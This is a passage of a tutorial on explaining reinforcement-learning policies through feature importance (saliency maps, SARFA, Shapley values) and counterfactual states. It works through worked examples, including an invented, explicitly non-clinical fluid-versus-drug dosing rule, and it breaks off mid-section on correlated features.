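# Explaining a reinforcement-learning policy to the people it advises: feature importance and counterfactual states

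## Policies, recommendations and two ways of explaining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. Some policies act on their own, as in a computer game, while others advise a person, such as a doctor choosing a drug dose. That person usually sees the recommendation but not the reasons for it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to supply those reasons. An explanation may rank the features of the situation by how much they mattered, or it may show a slightly altered situation in which the policy would have recommended something else.

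### How an agent learns a policy

At each step of the training loop, the agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation, such as a game frame or a patient's measurements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values, so a patient's state might consist of blood pressure, heart rate and the fluid given so far. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Nobody tells it which action was correct. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning, names AlphaGo as the field's best-known success. AlphaGo is the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. One of ChatGPT's two training phases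 also uses reinforcement learning.

The quantity that training maximises is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 today, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so faster routes to the same reward score slightly higher. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

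The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Given good estimates of these values, the agent can simply choose the action with the highest one. Q-learning builds up the estimates gradually. Suppose the current estimate for some action is 5. The agent takes the action, earns a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action has a Q-value of 6. With γ = 0.9, the action's value based on this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, from 5 to 5.14. Over many repetitions, the estimates for early actions come to reflect the later rewards they lead to.

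Other methods adjust the policy directly without computing Q-values, or learn the policy and Q-values together. Some explanation techniques need Q-values, which not every policy comes with. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that even when Q-values are available, they are the agent's approximations and can be wrong.

### Why a deep network's policy is hard to read

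If a problem has only a few states, a table can hold all the Q-values, and anyone can look up why the agent chose one action over another. Game screens and patient records have far too many possible states for that. Agents for such problems store the policy in a neural network with many layers, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The policy then consists of a very large number of weights, and a doctor learns nothing from reading them one by one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that this opacity may reduce users' trust in the system and makes it harder for engineers to verify.

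Explaining a policy by looking inside its network takes a lot of work. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They inspected by hand all 96 channels of the network's working memory, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and could interpret many of them. A high number in one channel, for example, meant that a box on that square would later move right. When they wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels they believed carried the plan, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37. This suggests that the labels had some basis in how the network works. But they could not label 21 channels, even though they were specialists studying a network for a single puzzle with a handful of rules. A hospital could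 not do this for each recommendation. Most explanations that reach users therefore work from outside, by changing the policy's inputs and recording its outputs.

### Acting alone and advising a person

An agent can perform a task itself or advise the people who perform it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that moved from advising to acting. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, which human operators checked and applied. The operators learned some new practices from the software but found that applying its advice took too much effort. By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling itself every five minutes, within a deliberately narrow range, while the operators supervised and could switch it off.

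An explanation of an agent that acts alone mostly serves the engineers who test and repair it, but an explanation of an agent's advice may change what the person receiving it decides to do. The outcome therefore depends on both the policy and the person. The Q-value of a recommended action is defined on the assumption that the policy will also choose every later action, and this assumption fails if a doctor accepts today's recommendation but overrules tomorrow's.

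The clearest examples of policies that advise people come from medicine. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026) presents a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to physicians during surgery. Other groups have built similar recommenders for sepsis, an often deadly illness in which the body's extreme reaction to an infection causes its organs to begin failing. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that none of the sepsis treatment recommenders has entered practice, which they attribute to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. Critics of the early models found that they recommended nonsensical actions and under-treated the sickest patients. Doctors therefore have good reason to ask why such a system recommends a treatment, and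 the answer must help them identify bad recommendations as well as support good ones.

### Feature importance and counterfactual states

Both kinds of explanation are local, meaning that they explain one decision in one state, such as why the agent recommends this dose for this patient at this hour. A global explanation describes the agent's overall behaviour, for instance through a short set of rules that imitates the policy.

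Feature importance scores each feature of the state by how much it contributed to the decision, as measured by a stated method. For an image, the scores usually appear as highlights on the picture, known as a saliency map. Gajcin and Dusparic recount how a team led by Greydanus blurred parts of the screen in Atari games and measured how much the agent's decision changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, the agent was playing badly, and the map showed that it was paying no attention to the ghosts.

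A counterfactual state is a minimally changed state in which the policy would choose a different action. The idea is familiar from lending, where a rejected applicant may want to know what change would have got them the loan. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) applies it to game-playing agents. In one frame of Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but if a single enemy is removed, it moves right instead.

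The loan applicant can act on what they learn, perhaps by paying off a debt. The person watching Space Invaders cannot remove the enemy, and a doctor cannot raise a patient's blood pressure at will, but they can use the altered state to check whether the recommendation depends on something that ought to matter. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents and notes that counterfactual explanations remain under-represented among them.

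### Why sequences of decisions are harder to explain

Researchers developed most of these techniques for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers and makes one prediction at a time. A typical example is a program that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture." In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) attribute the small number of methods for reinforcement learning to its delayed rewards, the difficulty of assigning credit for them, and data points that depend on one another.

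If a patient leaves intensive care alive after 40 dosing decisions, the reward comes at the end and doesn't show which decisions helped, which did nothing, and which did harm that later doses repaired. An explanation of the twelfth dose has to refer to an outcome 28 decisions later.

There is also often no agreed best action to check a recommendation against, whereas an X-ray program can be checked against a radiologist's findings. Sivaraman and colleagues report that in sepsis it remains unclear whether to give vasopressors early or to favour fluids first. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. Researchers who test explanations have often asked people to predict the agent's next action instead. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) object that training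 optimises the total reward over an episode, not the next action for its own sake. A user might predict every action without knowing the agent's goal.

Each action also changes the states that follow. Giving a patient a litre of fluid changes the condition that the next treatment must address, whereas a program's reading of one X-ray has no effect on the next X-ray. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the causes of a decision may lie in the past or the future, and that explanations may have to mention goals, plans and unexpected events as well as features. In their example, an agent must carry a key to the lock of the same colour. The natural explanation for why it is heading right is that it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is in that direction.

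That argument needs a qualification, because if the state records which key the agent is carrying, a policy that responds only to the current state needs no access to the past, and "holding the blue key" is one more feature to rank. The past matters separately when the state omits relevant information, or when the network keeps a memory of earlier steps, as the Sokoban network does. The future is harder to account for. A ranking of features can correctly describe how the policy responds to the current state and still leave out what the action was meant to achieve. Olson and colleagues state that their altered frames do not explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

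### An invented policy

A policy simple enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It is an illustration, not medical guidance, and no one should treat a patient by it. The state has three features: blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, lactate (a substance whose level in the blood tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen) in millimoles per litre, and the litres of fluid already given. The policy chooses between a blood-pressure drug and more fluid by computing

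D = 0.1 × (65 − pressure) + 0.5 × (lactate − 2) + 1 × (litres of fluid given − 2)

The policy recommends the drug when D is positive and recommends more fluid otherwise. D corresponds to the drug's Q-value minus the fluid's Q-value in a trained agent.

For a patient with a pressure of 60, a lactate of 3 and 2.5 litres given, the terms are 0.1 × 5, 0.5 × 1 and 1 × 0.5. So D = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the policy recommends the drug. The three features contribute equally to this sum, but their importance scores depend on what one compares the patient with.

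Even with this small rule, following one recommendation can change the state that the next one depends on. Another patient has a pressure of 62, a lactate of 2 and has been given 1.5 litres of fluid. Here D = 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the policy recommends more fluid. The doctor gives half a litre, which brings the total to 2 litres but doesn't change the pressure or lactate. Now D = 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.3, so the policy recommends the drug.

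### Three separate questions

The formula is useful because anyone can check an explanation against it. If a display listed heart rate as the reason for the recommendation, it would be wrong, because the formula doesn't include heart rate. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the policy. A deep network has no short formula to compare with, so testing an explanation's faithfulness takes experiments on the network itself.

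Whether users understand the policy is a separate question. A doctor who understands the invented policy can predict what it will recommend for the next patient, or say what it leaves out. Asking doctors whether they feel they understand it is a poor substitute for testing this. Towers and colleagues showed 100 people explanations of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to pick which of four goals each agent was pursuing. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they picked the right goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue on similar grounds that ratings of confidence or understanding record users' opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works for a given task.

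The last question is whether people make better decisions. When a policy advises them, they need to rely on it appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Understanding the policy can help them do this. For example, heart failure can limit how much fluid a patient may safely receive, so a doctor who knows that the invented policy has no feature for heart failure will be wary of its advice to give more. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that highly accurate systems may still fail to improve decisions, and that explanations have had mixed effects on reliance and performance across studies.

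A good result on one of these questions does not settle the others. A perfectly faithful account of the invented formula would not show whether the drug is the better treatment. A false explanation might also help doctors decide better, just by making them look at the patient for longer.

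## Deciding which question the explanation must answer

A doctor who asks why a policy recommends a drug may be asking any of several questions, and each needs a different kind of explanation. For the first patient (pressure 60, lactate 3, 2.5 litres of fluid), D was 1.5 and the invented policy recommended the drug.

The doctor may want to know which measurements the policy responded to. Feature importance would give pressure, lactate and fluid a score each. Or the doctor may want to know what would have changed the recommendation. A counterfactual state would show this. One example is the same patient with a pressure of 75 and everything else unchanged. D would then be −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the policy would recommend fluid.

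Neither explanation describes the predicted outcome of giving the patient the drug. The drug's Q-value is 1.5 higher than the fluid's, but the formula doesn't show what training rewarded, which might be better blood pressure within the hour or a better chance of leaving hospital alive. Someone who will work with the system for months may also care less about the recommendation for this one patient than about how the policy behaves across all patients.

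*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviewed 189 studies and sorted users' questions into six types: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if the situation changed, and how to get it to take a particular action from the current state. Feature importance answers the "why" question, but only by showing where in the input the agent is looking. Some importance methods can also describe the agent's overall behaviour.

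### Two answers to "why not"

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, draw on research into how people explain things to one another. Someone who asks "Why X?" usually means "Why X instead of Y?", often without mentioning Y. A doctor looking at the invented recommendation probably wants to know why the policy chose the drug instead of more fluid.

The surveys differ on which method answers that question. Saulières assigns it to counterfactual states, which would explain, for example, that the policy chose the drug because the pressure is 60 and not 75. Bekkemoen assigns it mainly to methods that compare what the two actions would lead to, and lists counterfactual states under "what if" and "how to" questions.

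Both readings are reasonable, but a designer can't substitute one for the other. From the figure of 75, the doctor learns where the policy's threshold lies for this patient, but not what fluid would do to the patient. A comparison of outcomes is closer to what a doctor needs when considering whether to overrule the advice, but it leaves out what about the patient led to the recommendation. A counterfactual state is also easier to check, because anyone can feed it to the policy and see what it recommends, while checking a predicted outcome requires knowing how patients respond to treatment.

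### How the surveys sort the methods

Researchers have not agreed on how to divide the field. The survey by Puiutta and Veith, the first as far as Bekkemoen knows, took two distinctions from work on supervised learning. An explanation is either global or local, and either intrinsic, meaning that the policy itself is simple enough to read, or post hoc, meaning that someone analyses the policy after training. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents that pursue several objectives at once, still describes this division as commonly used. The division helps a team that cannot retrain its finished policy, since that team has to work post hoc, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a saliency map and a counterfactual state, because both are local and usually post hoc.

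Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a division based on the part of the agent being explained. They chose 49 papers from 92 candidates and sorted them into three groups:

- Feature importance covers what in the current state affected a single action.
- "Learning process and MDP" covers the training experiences behind the agent's behaviour and the components of the task, such as its rewards. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal description of a task's states, actions, rewards and transitions.)
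- Policy-level explanations cover long-term behaviour.

Counterfactual states appear within feature importance under "other", with the altered game frames of Olson and colleagues as the example.

Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. For single actions, Saulières separates feature importance from expected outcomes and, like the other survey, puts counterfactual states under feature importance. Of the 54 works on feature importance, 32 concern saliency maps, 15 use general-purpose methods and only five concern counterfactual states. The general-purpose methods are mostly Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. A reader who looks up "feature importance" in either survey will therefore find methods that answer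 two different questions.

How a survey groups its papers also affects which topics look neglected. Milani and colleagues describe explanations of long-term behaviour as less studied, whereas Saulières counts more works on whole policies (176) than on single actions (90) or sequences (13). Part of the difference comes from readable policies, such as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Milani and colleagues place these under feature importance, while Saulières places them under policy, where they make up about half of that group. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the related objection that some methods belong in more than one of Milani and colleagues' groups. For instance, a policy written as a readable program can also explain the agent's long-term goal.

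A more recent scheme, in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), sorts explanations into four levels by whether they identify important features, critical steps in an episode, influential training data, or the workings of a policy that is readable by design. The step level matters for treatment because its methods try to pick out the few doses that most affected the result, which a ranking of the features behind one dose cannot do.

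Bekkemoen's list is the most practical of these schemes for choosing an explanation because it begins with what the user wants to know. The other schemes are more useful for finding a method afterwards. Milani and colleagues note that users may assume an explanation shows a cause when it shows only a correlation, which is a good reason to settle the question openly. They also warn about plain-language explanations that sound plausible but have no basis in how the agent made its decision. Such explanations may increase trust without justifying it.

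### Explaining expectations, goals and overall behaviour

The simplest way to explain what an agent expects is to give a probability. One group of methods records how often each action has led to success. In an example from Milani and colleagues, the explanation might be that one action gives an 85% chance of completing the task and the alternative 38%. Other methods predict the states that would follow each action.

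Reward decomposition shows which goal an action serves. The designer splits the reward into named parts before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the invented policy's reward had one part for restoring blood pressure and another for avoiding too much fluid. The drug's lead of 1.5 might then consist of 0.2 for pressure and 1.3 for avoiding fluid. A doctor would learn that the policy recommends the drug mainly because it avoids giving more fluid, and could judge whether that concern applies to this patient. The reward is split before training, so a team that thinks of this question only after training may have to train the policy again.

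For overall behaviour, one approach is to show the user a selection of states. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that Bekkemoen recommends for questions about how an agent works, picks states in which the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimates. Milani and colleagues give the measure as

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

With only two actions, this is the absolute value of D. The first invented patient scores 1.5. The second, whose D was −0.2, scores only 0.2, so a short summary would probably leave this patient out. Yet the second patient's recommendation is easier to reverse. A fall in pressure from 62 to 59 would switch it from fluid to the drug, while the first patient's pressure would have to rise by 15. Someone looking for recommendations that a small measurement error could reverse therefore needs counterfactual states as well as a summary.

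Another approach is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree gives more detail than a selection of states, and a reader can follow its branches to see why the tree chose one action over another. But the reader is then studying the tree rather than the network itself. Milani and colleagues note that such a tree learns only from states the original policy encountered, and may be unreliable in new ones.

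### Matching explanations to users

What counts as an explanation depends partly on what the listener already knows. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a person with lung disease who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows the address needs to hear how particles from the incinerator damage the lungs, while someone who already knows about that damage needs to hear where the person lives. Similarly, a doctor already knows that low blood pressure is dangerous, but may not know what the policy leaves out.

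Technical staff can misjudge which question an explanation must answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes what tends to go wrong when engineers hand over predictive models in general. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The people who must act on its predictions want to know how a prediction would change under an intervention they could carry out, and whether they can trust the data.

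The table applies the surveys' recommendations to four users. An acceptance tester decides whether a finished system is fit for use, and an operator supervises it while it runs. The pairings follow from what each method shows, not from tests with these users.

| User | Question | Suitable explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the agent reacting to something irrelevant? | Feature importance | Whether the reaction helps the agent earn reward |
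| Developer | Which step led to the failure? | Ranking of the episode's steps by their effect on the final reward | What the policy responded to at that step |
| Acceptance tester | How does the policy behave across the cases it will meet? | Selected states, or a decision tree that imitates the policy | Cases outside the selection, or where the tree and the policy differ |
| Acceptance tester | How small a change would reverse this recommendation? | Counterfactual state | Which of the two recommendations is better |
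| Operator | What will it do next, and when does it do that? | Short description of intended behaviour | Whether the behaviour is sensible |
| Operator | Which goal does this action serve? | Reward decomposition | Whether the agent's estimates are right |
| Doctor | What about this patient led to the recommendation? | Feature importance | What would have changed it |
| Doctor | What would happen if I gave fluid instead? | Counterfactual outcome | Whether the prediction holds for this patient |

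The operator's first question needs an answer that a busy person can understand quickly. Bekkemoen describes a method by Hayes and Shah that lets people ask a robot when it performs a given action. A typical reply is that it inspects a part when it detects one and the stock feed is on. Someone has to write the question templates by hand, which limits how far the method scales. Developers can use much denser displays, such as interactive charts of Q-values and action frequencies during training, but these assume knowledge of reinforcement learning that few doctors have.

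One person may need several rows. After reading the feature scores, a doctor may want to know how far the pressure must rise before the policy stops recommending the drug, which a counterfactual state can show.

### Which agents the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from games and from policies whose input is a table of measurements. According to Saulières, researchers ran most saliency-map experiments on Atari games, where the state is a picture. Shapley values are more common where the state is a list of numbers. Bekkemoen cites their use in traffic signals, crane control and emergency control of a power grid, and the use of a different importance method for an agent that controls blood glucose. Bekkemoen also notes that many studies test their methods on games or toy problems even when the methods may be intended for other tasks. If a saliency map helps someone follow Ms. Pac-Man,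 that is only weak evidence that a similar explanation would help with a table of laboratory results, where features have no position on a screen and the reader already has firm views about what they mean.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning are a separate case, and Cheng and colleagues called explaining them an open challenge in 2025. Some of the work they describe uses influence functions to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. These functions estimate how the model would change if one training example were given more weight or removed. The researchers who tried this on language models got poor results. One possible reason is that a change in the model's weights need not produce a matching change in what it writes. These methods also address where a behaviour came from rather than which features mattered to one decision.

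Few explanation methods have been tested with users. Puiutta and Veith found that five of the thirteen methods they selected had been evaluated for whether non-experts found the explanation satisfying or useful. Only three of those five offered the "why this and not that" explanations that people tend to want. In Saulières's much larger collection, which runs to 2024, 55 of 238 works (about 23%) included a user study. The same number compared their explanations with those of another method. A developer who has settled on feature importance therefore has few direct comparisons to help choose among the many ways of computing it.

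## Computing which features mattered to a decision

Most methods for scoring features hide or change part of the state, query the policy again, and record how much its output changes. They differ in what replaces the hidden part, which output they record, and whether they hide features one at a time or in groups. Any of these choices can change the ranking of features for the same policy and patient.

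### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents whose network has two outputs. The actor gives each action a score, which the network then turns into a probability, and the critic estimates the future reward. Their method measures the importance of one spot on the screen in three steps:

1. Blur the whole frame I to get a second frame, A.
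2. Mix the two frames so that only the area around the chosen spot is blurred: I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A. The mask M is largest at the chosen pixel and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Feed I′ to the network in place of the current frame, leave all earlier frames as they were, and compute S = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of (old score − new score)².

For the critic, the last step uses half the squared change in estimated reward.

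Blurring a spot on the screen only makes the position of a ball or a ghost less certain. A grey square would hide the spot more thoroughly, but it would also add edges and colours that the policy might react to. An older method computes how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It is fast, but the changes need not resemble any screen the game could show. Blurring takes one query per spot. A frame of 80 by 80 pixels would need 6,400 queries, so Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 queries, and enlarged the result.

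In Pong, the maps suggested that as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats this predictable opponent. From watching it play, they had first thought that it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shot at the top. However, the network has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. The ball's position could still have reached the policy through earlier frames, so a low score means only that the latest image of the ball added little.

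The formula also squares the changes and sums them over all actions. A bright spot on the map may therefore have affected an action the agent didn't choose, and the map doesn't show whether the spot counted for or against the chosen action.

### Scoring the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes White's position much worse, which lowers the Q-value of every move. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal only makes a different bishop move more attractive.

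Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), treats these as two separate faults. Let s be the position, s′ the position with one piece removed, and â the chosen move. The first step turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen move loses:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / sum over all moves a of exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

This is the specificity term. The relevance term leaves out the chosen move, computes shares for the remaining moves in the same way, and measures how far removing the piece shifts them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

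K = 1 / (1 + KL)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, so the best move has a share of 0.58. If removing a piece lowers all three values by 1, the shares don't change and the piece scores 0. This solves the problem of the queen. If removing another piece raises the second move's value from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, the best move's share falls to 0.24. Δp is 0.33, K is 0.75 and the score is 0.46. With K fixed at 1, which removes the relevance term, the score would be 0.50, so the term only slightly reduces the score for an effect like the pawn's here. When Δp is much smaller than K, the formula gives roughly 2 × Δp whatever K is. The relevance term makes a large difference only when the values of the other moves change drastically.

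When a policy has only two actions, as the invented one does, only one remains after the chosen action is left out. That action's share is always 1, so the relevance term has no effect. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. In the invented policy, resetting the patient's pressure from 60 to 65 lowers D from 1.5 to 1 and the drug's share from 0.82 to 0.73. If every Q-value were ten times larger, the policy would make the same recommendations, but the drug's share would be above 0.999 at both pressures, and pressure would score close to zero.

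Puri and colleagues also asked chess experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. The harmonic mean of the two terms matched the experts' choices better than the average, the geometric mean or the minimum. This measures agreement with experts about the position, but Stockfish may have arrived at the move differently.

### Sharing credit among features

Hiding one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a self-driving car at a junction where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. In one version, either the arrow or the distance is enough to make the car turn right, and with neither it picks a direction at random. The car still turns right if only the arrow or only the distance is hidden, so both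 would score 0, although the car needs at least one of them to be sure of turning right.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the members of a group, avoid this. One reveals the features one by one, records how much each adds at the moment it appears, and averages over all possible orders. If the arrow comes first, it raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25, and so is that of the distance. In general, for feature i,

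φᵢ = sum over C of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, C is each set of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the policy's output when it has only the features in C. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties:

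- The scores add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.
- If one combines two outputs by a weighted sum, the scores combine in the same way.
- Two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- A feature that never adds anything gets 0.

These guarantees concern how the formula divides v among the features, but they don't specify v itself. A trained policy has no defined output when part of the state is missing. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same three researchers proposed defining v(C) as the policy's average output over all the states that the agent visits and that match the current state on the features in C, with more weight on states it visits more often.

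### The action, the result and the prediction

The output that v measures can be the probability that the agent takes a certain action, the return it achieves, or the return that it or an observer predicts. The road-sign example shows how much these three can differ. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 on arrival. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right takes the car off the map. The table gives the arrow's score at each junction, and the distance has the same scores.

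| What v measures | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return the car achieves | 0 | 2.5 |
| Return an observer predicts | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The explanation of the achieved return assumes that the car acts on partial information at this one junction and normally everywhere else. At the first junction, turning at random doesn't lower the return, so the sign scores 0 even though it determined which way the car went. At the second, the correct turn brings 9 and the wrong one −1, so guessing brings 4 on average. The sign therefore scores 5, split equally between the arrow and the distance. In the explanation of the prediction, an observer who can't see the sign would expect 8.5, the average of the two junctions. Seeing the sign lowers the estimate to 8 at the first junction and raises it to 9 at the second.

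Beechey and colleagues found similar differences between scores in games. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so every square scores 0 for the predicted return. For the achieved return, the two opposing marks that the agent must block score highest. In a version of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code, one clue had a positive score for the agent's next guess and a negative one for the predicted return. The clue helped the agent choose the guess but ruled out fewer codes than another clue might have.

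A feature can also make the best move more likely without improving the agent's return to the same extent. In one small grid from the 2023 paper, the horizontal position contributed more than the vertical position to the probability of the best move. But the two contributed equally to the return the agent achieved, because knowing only the horizontal position also made the worst move more likely.

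A feature-importance chart could mislead a doctor if it isn't labeled with the quantity it explains. Patients with high lactate tend to do badly whichever treatment they get, so lactate could be the most important feature in a chart of the predicted return even if it has no effect on the choice between drug and fluid. According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier teams ran SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on the agent's value estimates, and such results are easy to misread in this way.

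The achieved return is the hardest target to compute because it requires finding out how well the agent would perform without a feature. Researchers can test this in a game by letting the agent play, but for patients they would have to estimate the result from past records. Beechey and Şimşek (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) note that learning from stored experience works only if that experience covers enough of the relevant situations.

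### Comparing two actions

A doctor who asks why the policy chose the drug instead of fluid needs a target that involves both. Counterfactual Shapley Values, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, use the difference between two Q-values:

v = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, other action)

A second version averages this difference over all the other actions. Despite the name, both versions produce a score for each feature, not a counterfactual state.

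One test uses a small grid in which moving right is always best. It replaces each Q-value with the value of the state that the move leads to, which is the return the agent can expect from there. For an agent in one corner, the row contributes 3.2 to the value of the state reached by moving right, and the column contributes 7.8. For moving up, the contributions are 3.2 and 5.8. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the row a score of 0 and the column a score of 2. The row affects how much reward the agent can expect after either move, but it doesn't favour one move over the other.

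The method needs no new formula. A builder who already has Shapley values for each action's Q-value can subtract one action's values from the other's. The second of Shapley's four properties guarantees that the results are the Shapley values for the difference between the two Q-values.

Shi and colleagues compute v in a more questionable way, by training a separate policy for every set of features. Three features need 8 training runs, and 20 would need more than a million. They tested only small problems, such as a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Beechey and colleagues object to retraining in general, arguing that an agent trained without a feature is solving a different problem and may not act as the original agent would if the feature were missing.

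### One patient, several rankings

In the invented policy, D is already the difference between the two Q-values, so we can use it directly as the target. For the first patient (pressure 60, lactate 3, 2.5 litres of fluid), D is 1.5. To compute importance, we must choose a reference state, whose values are used for features that haven't yet been given to the policy.

For a reference patient with a pressure of 65, a lactate of 2 and 2 litres given, D is 0. Replacing any one of these values with the real patient's adds 0.5 to D. The order of replacement makes no difference, because each feature has its own term in the formula. The three features therefore tie, and their scores add up to 1.5.

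If only the reference pressure changes, to 60, D for the reference patient becomes 0.5. Replacing 60 with 60 adds nothing, so blood pressure scores 0 and the other two features score 0.5 each, which add up to the remaining 1. The doctor's chart would show blood pressure playing no part in the recommendation of a blood-pressure drug, although neither the patient nor the policy has changed.

Both sets of scores are correct. The first compares the patient with someone whose pressure is 65, and the second with someone whose pressure is just as low. On a ward where nearly everyone has low pressure, the second comparison might be more informative, since it shows how this patient differs from the others. But if two hospitals each used their own average patient as the reference, they could get different charts for the same patient from the same policy.

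The results change again if the target is the recommendation itself, counted as 1 for the drug and 0 for fluid.

| Target | Reference pressure | Pressure | Lactate | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recommendation | 65 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommendation | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the policy starts by recommending fluid, and any one of the patient's real values switches it to the drug. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first in a third of the orders. In the last row, the policy recommends the drug before it has any of the patient's values, so there is no change to divide among the features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action throughout and its feature scores were negligible.

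Hiding one feature at a time would also have given all three features a score of zero with the reference pressure of 65. This is because replacing any single value in the real patient's record with its reference value lowers D only to 1, and the policy still recommends the drug.

### Features that move together

Medical measurements are often correlated, and the two standard ways of handling this can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a feature matters. Suppose the patient's record also contains heart rate, which the invented formula does not use. Half the patients on the ward have a pressure of 60 and a heart rate of 110, and the other half have a pressure of 65 and a heart rate of 80. The pressure term in D is then 0.5 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.25 on average.

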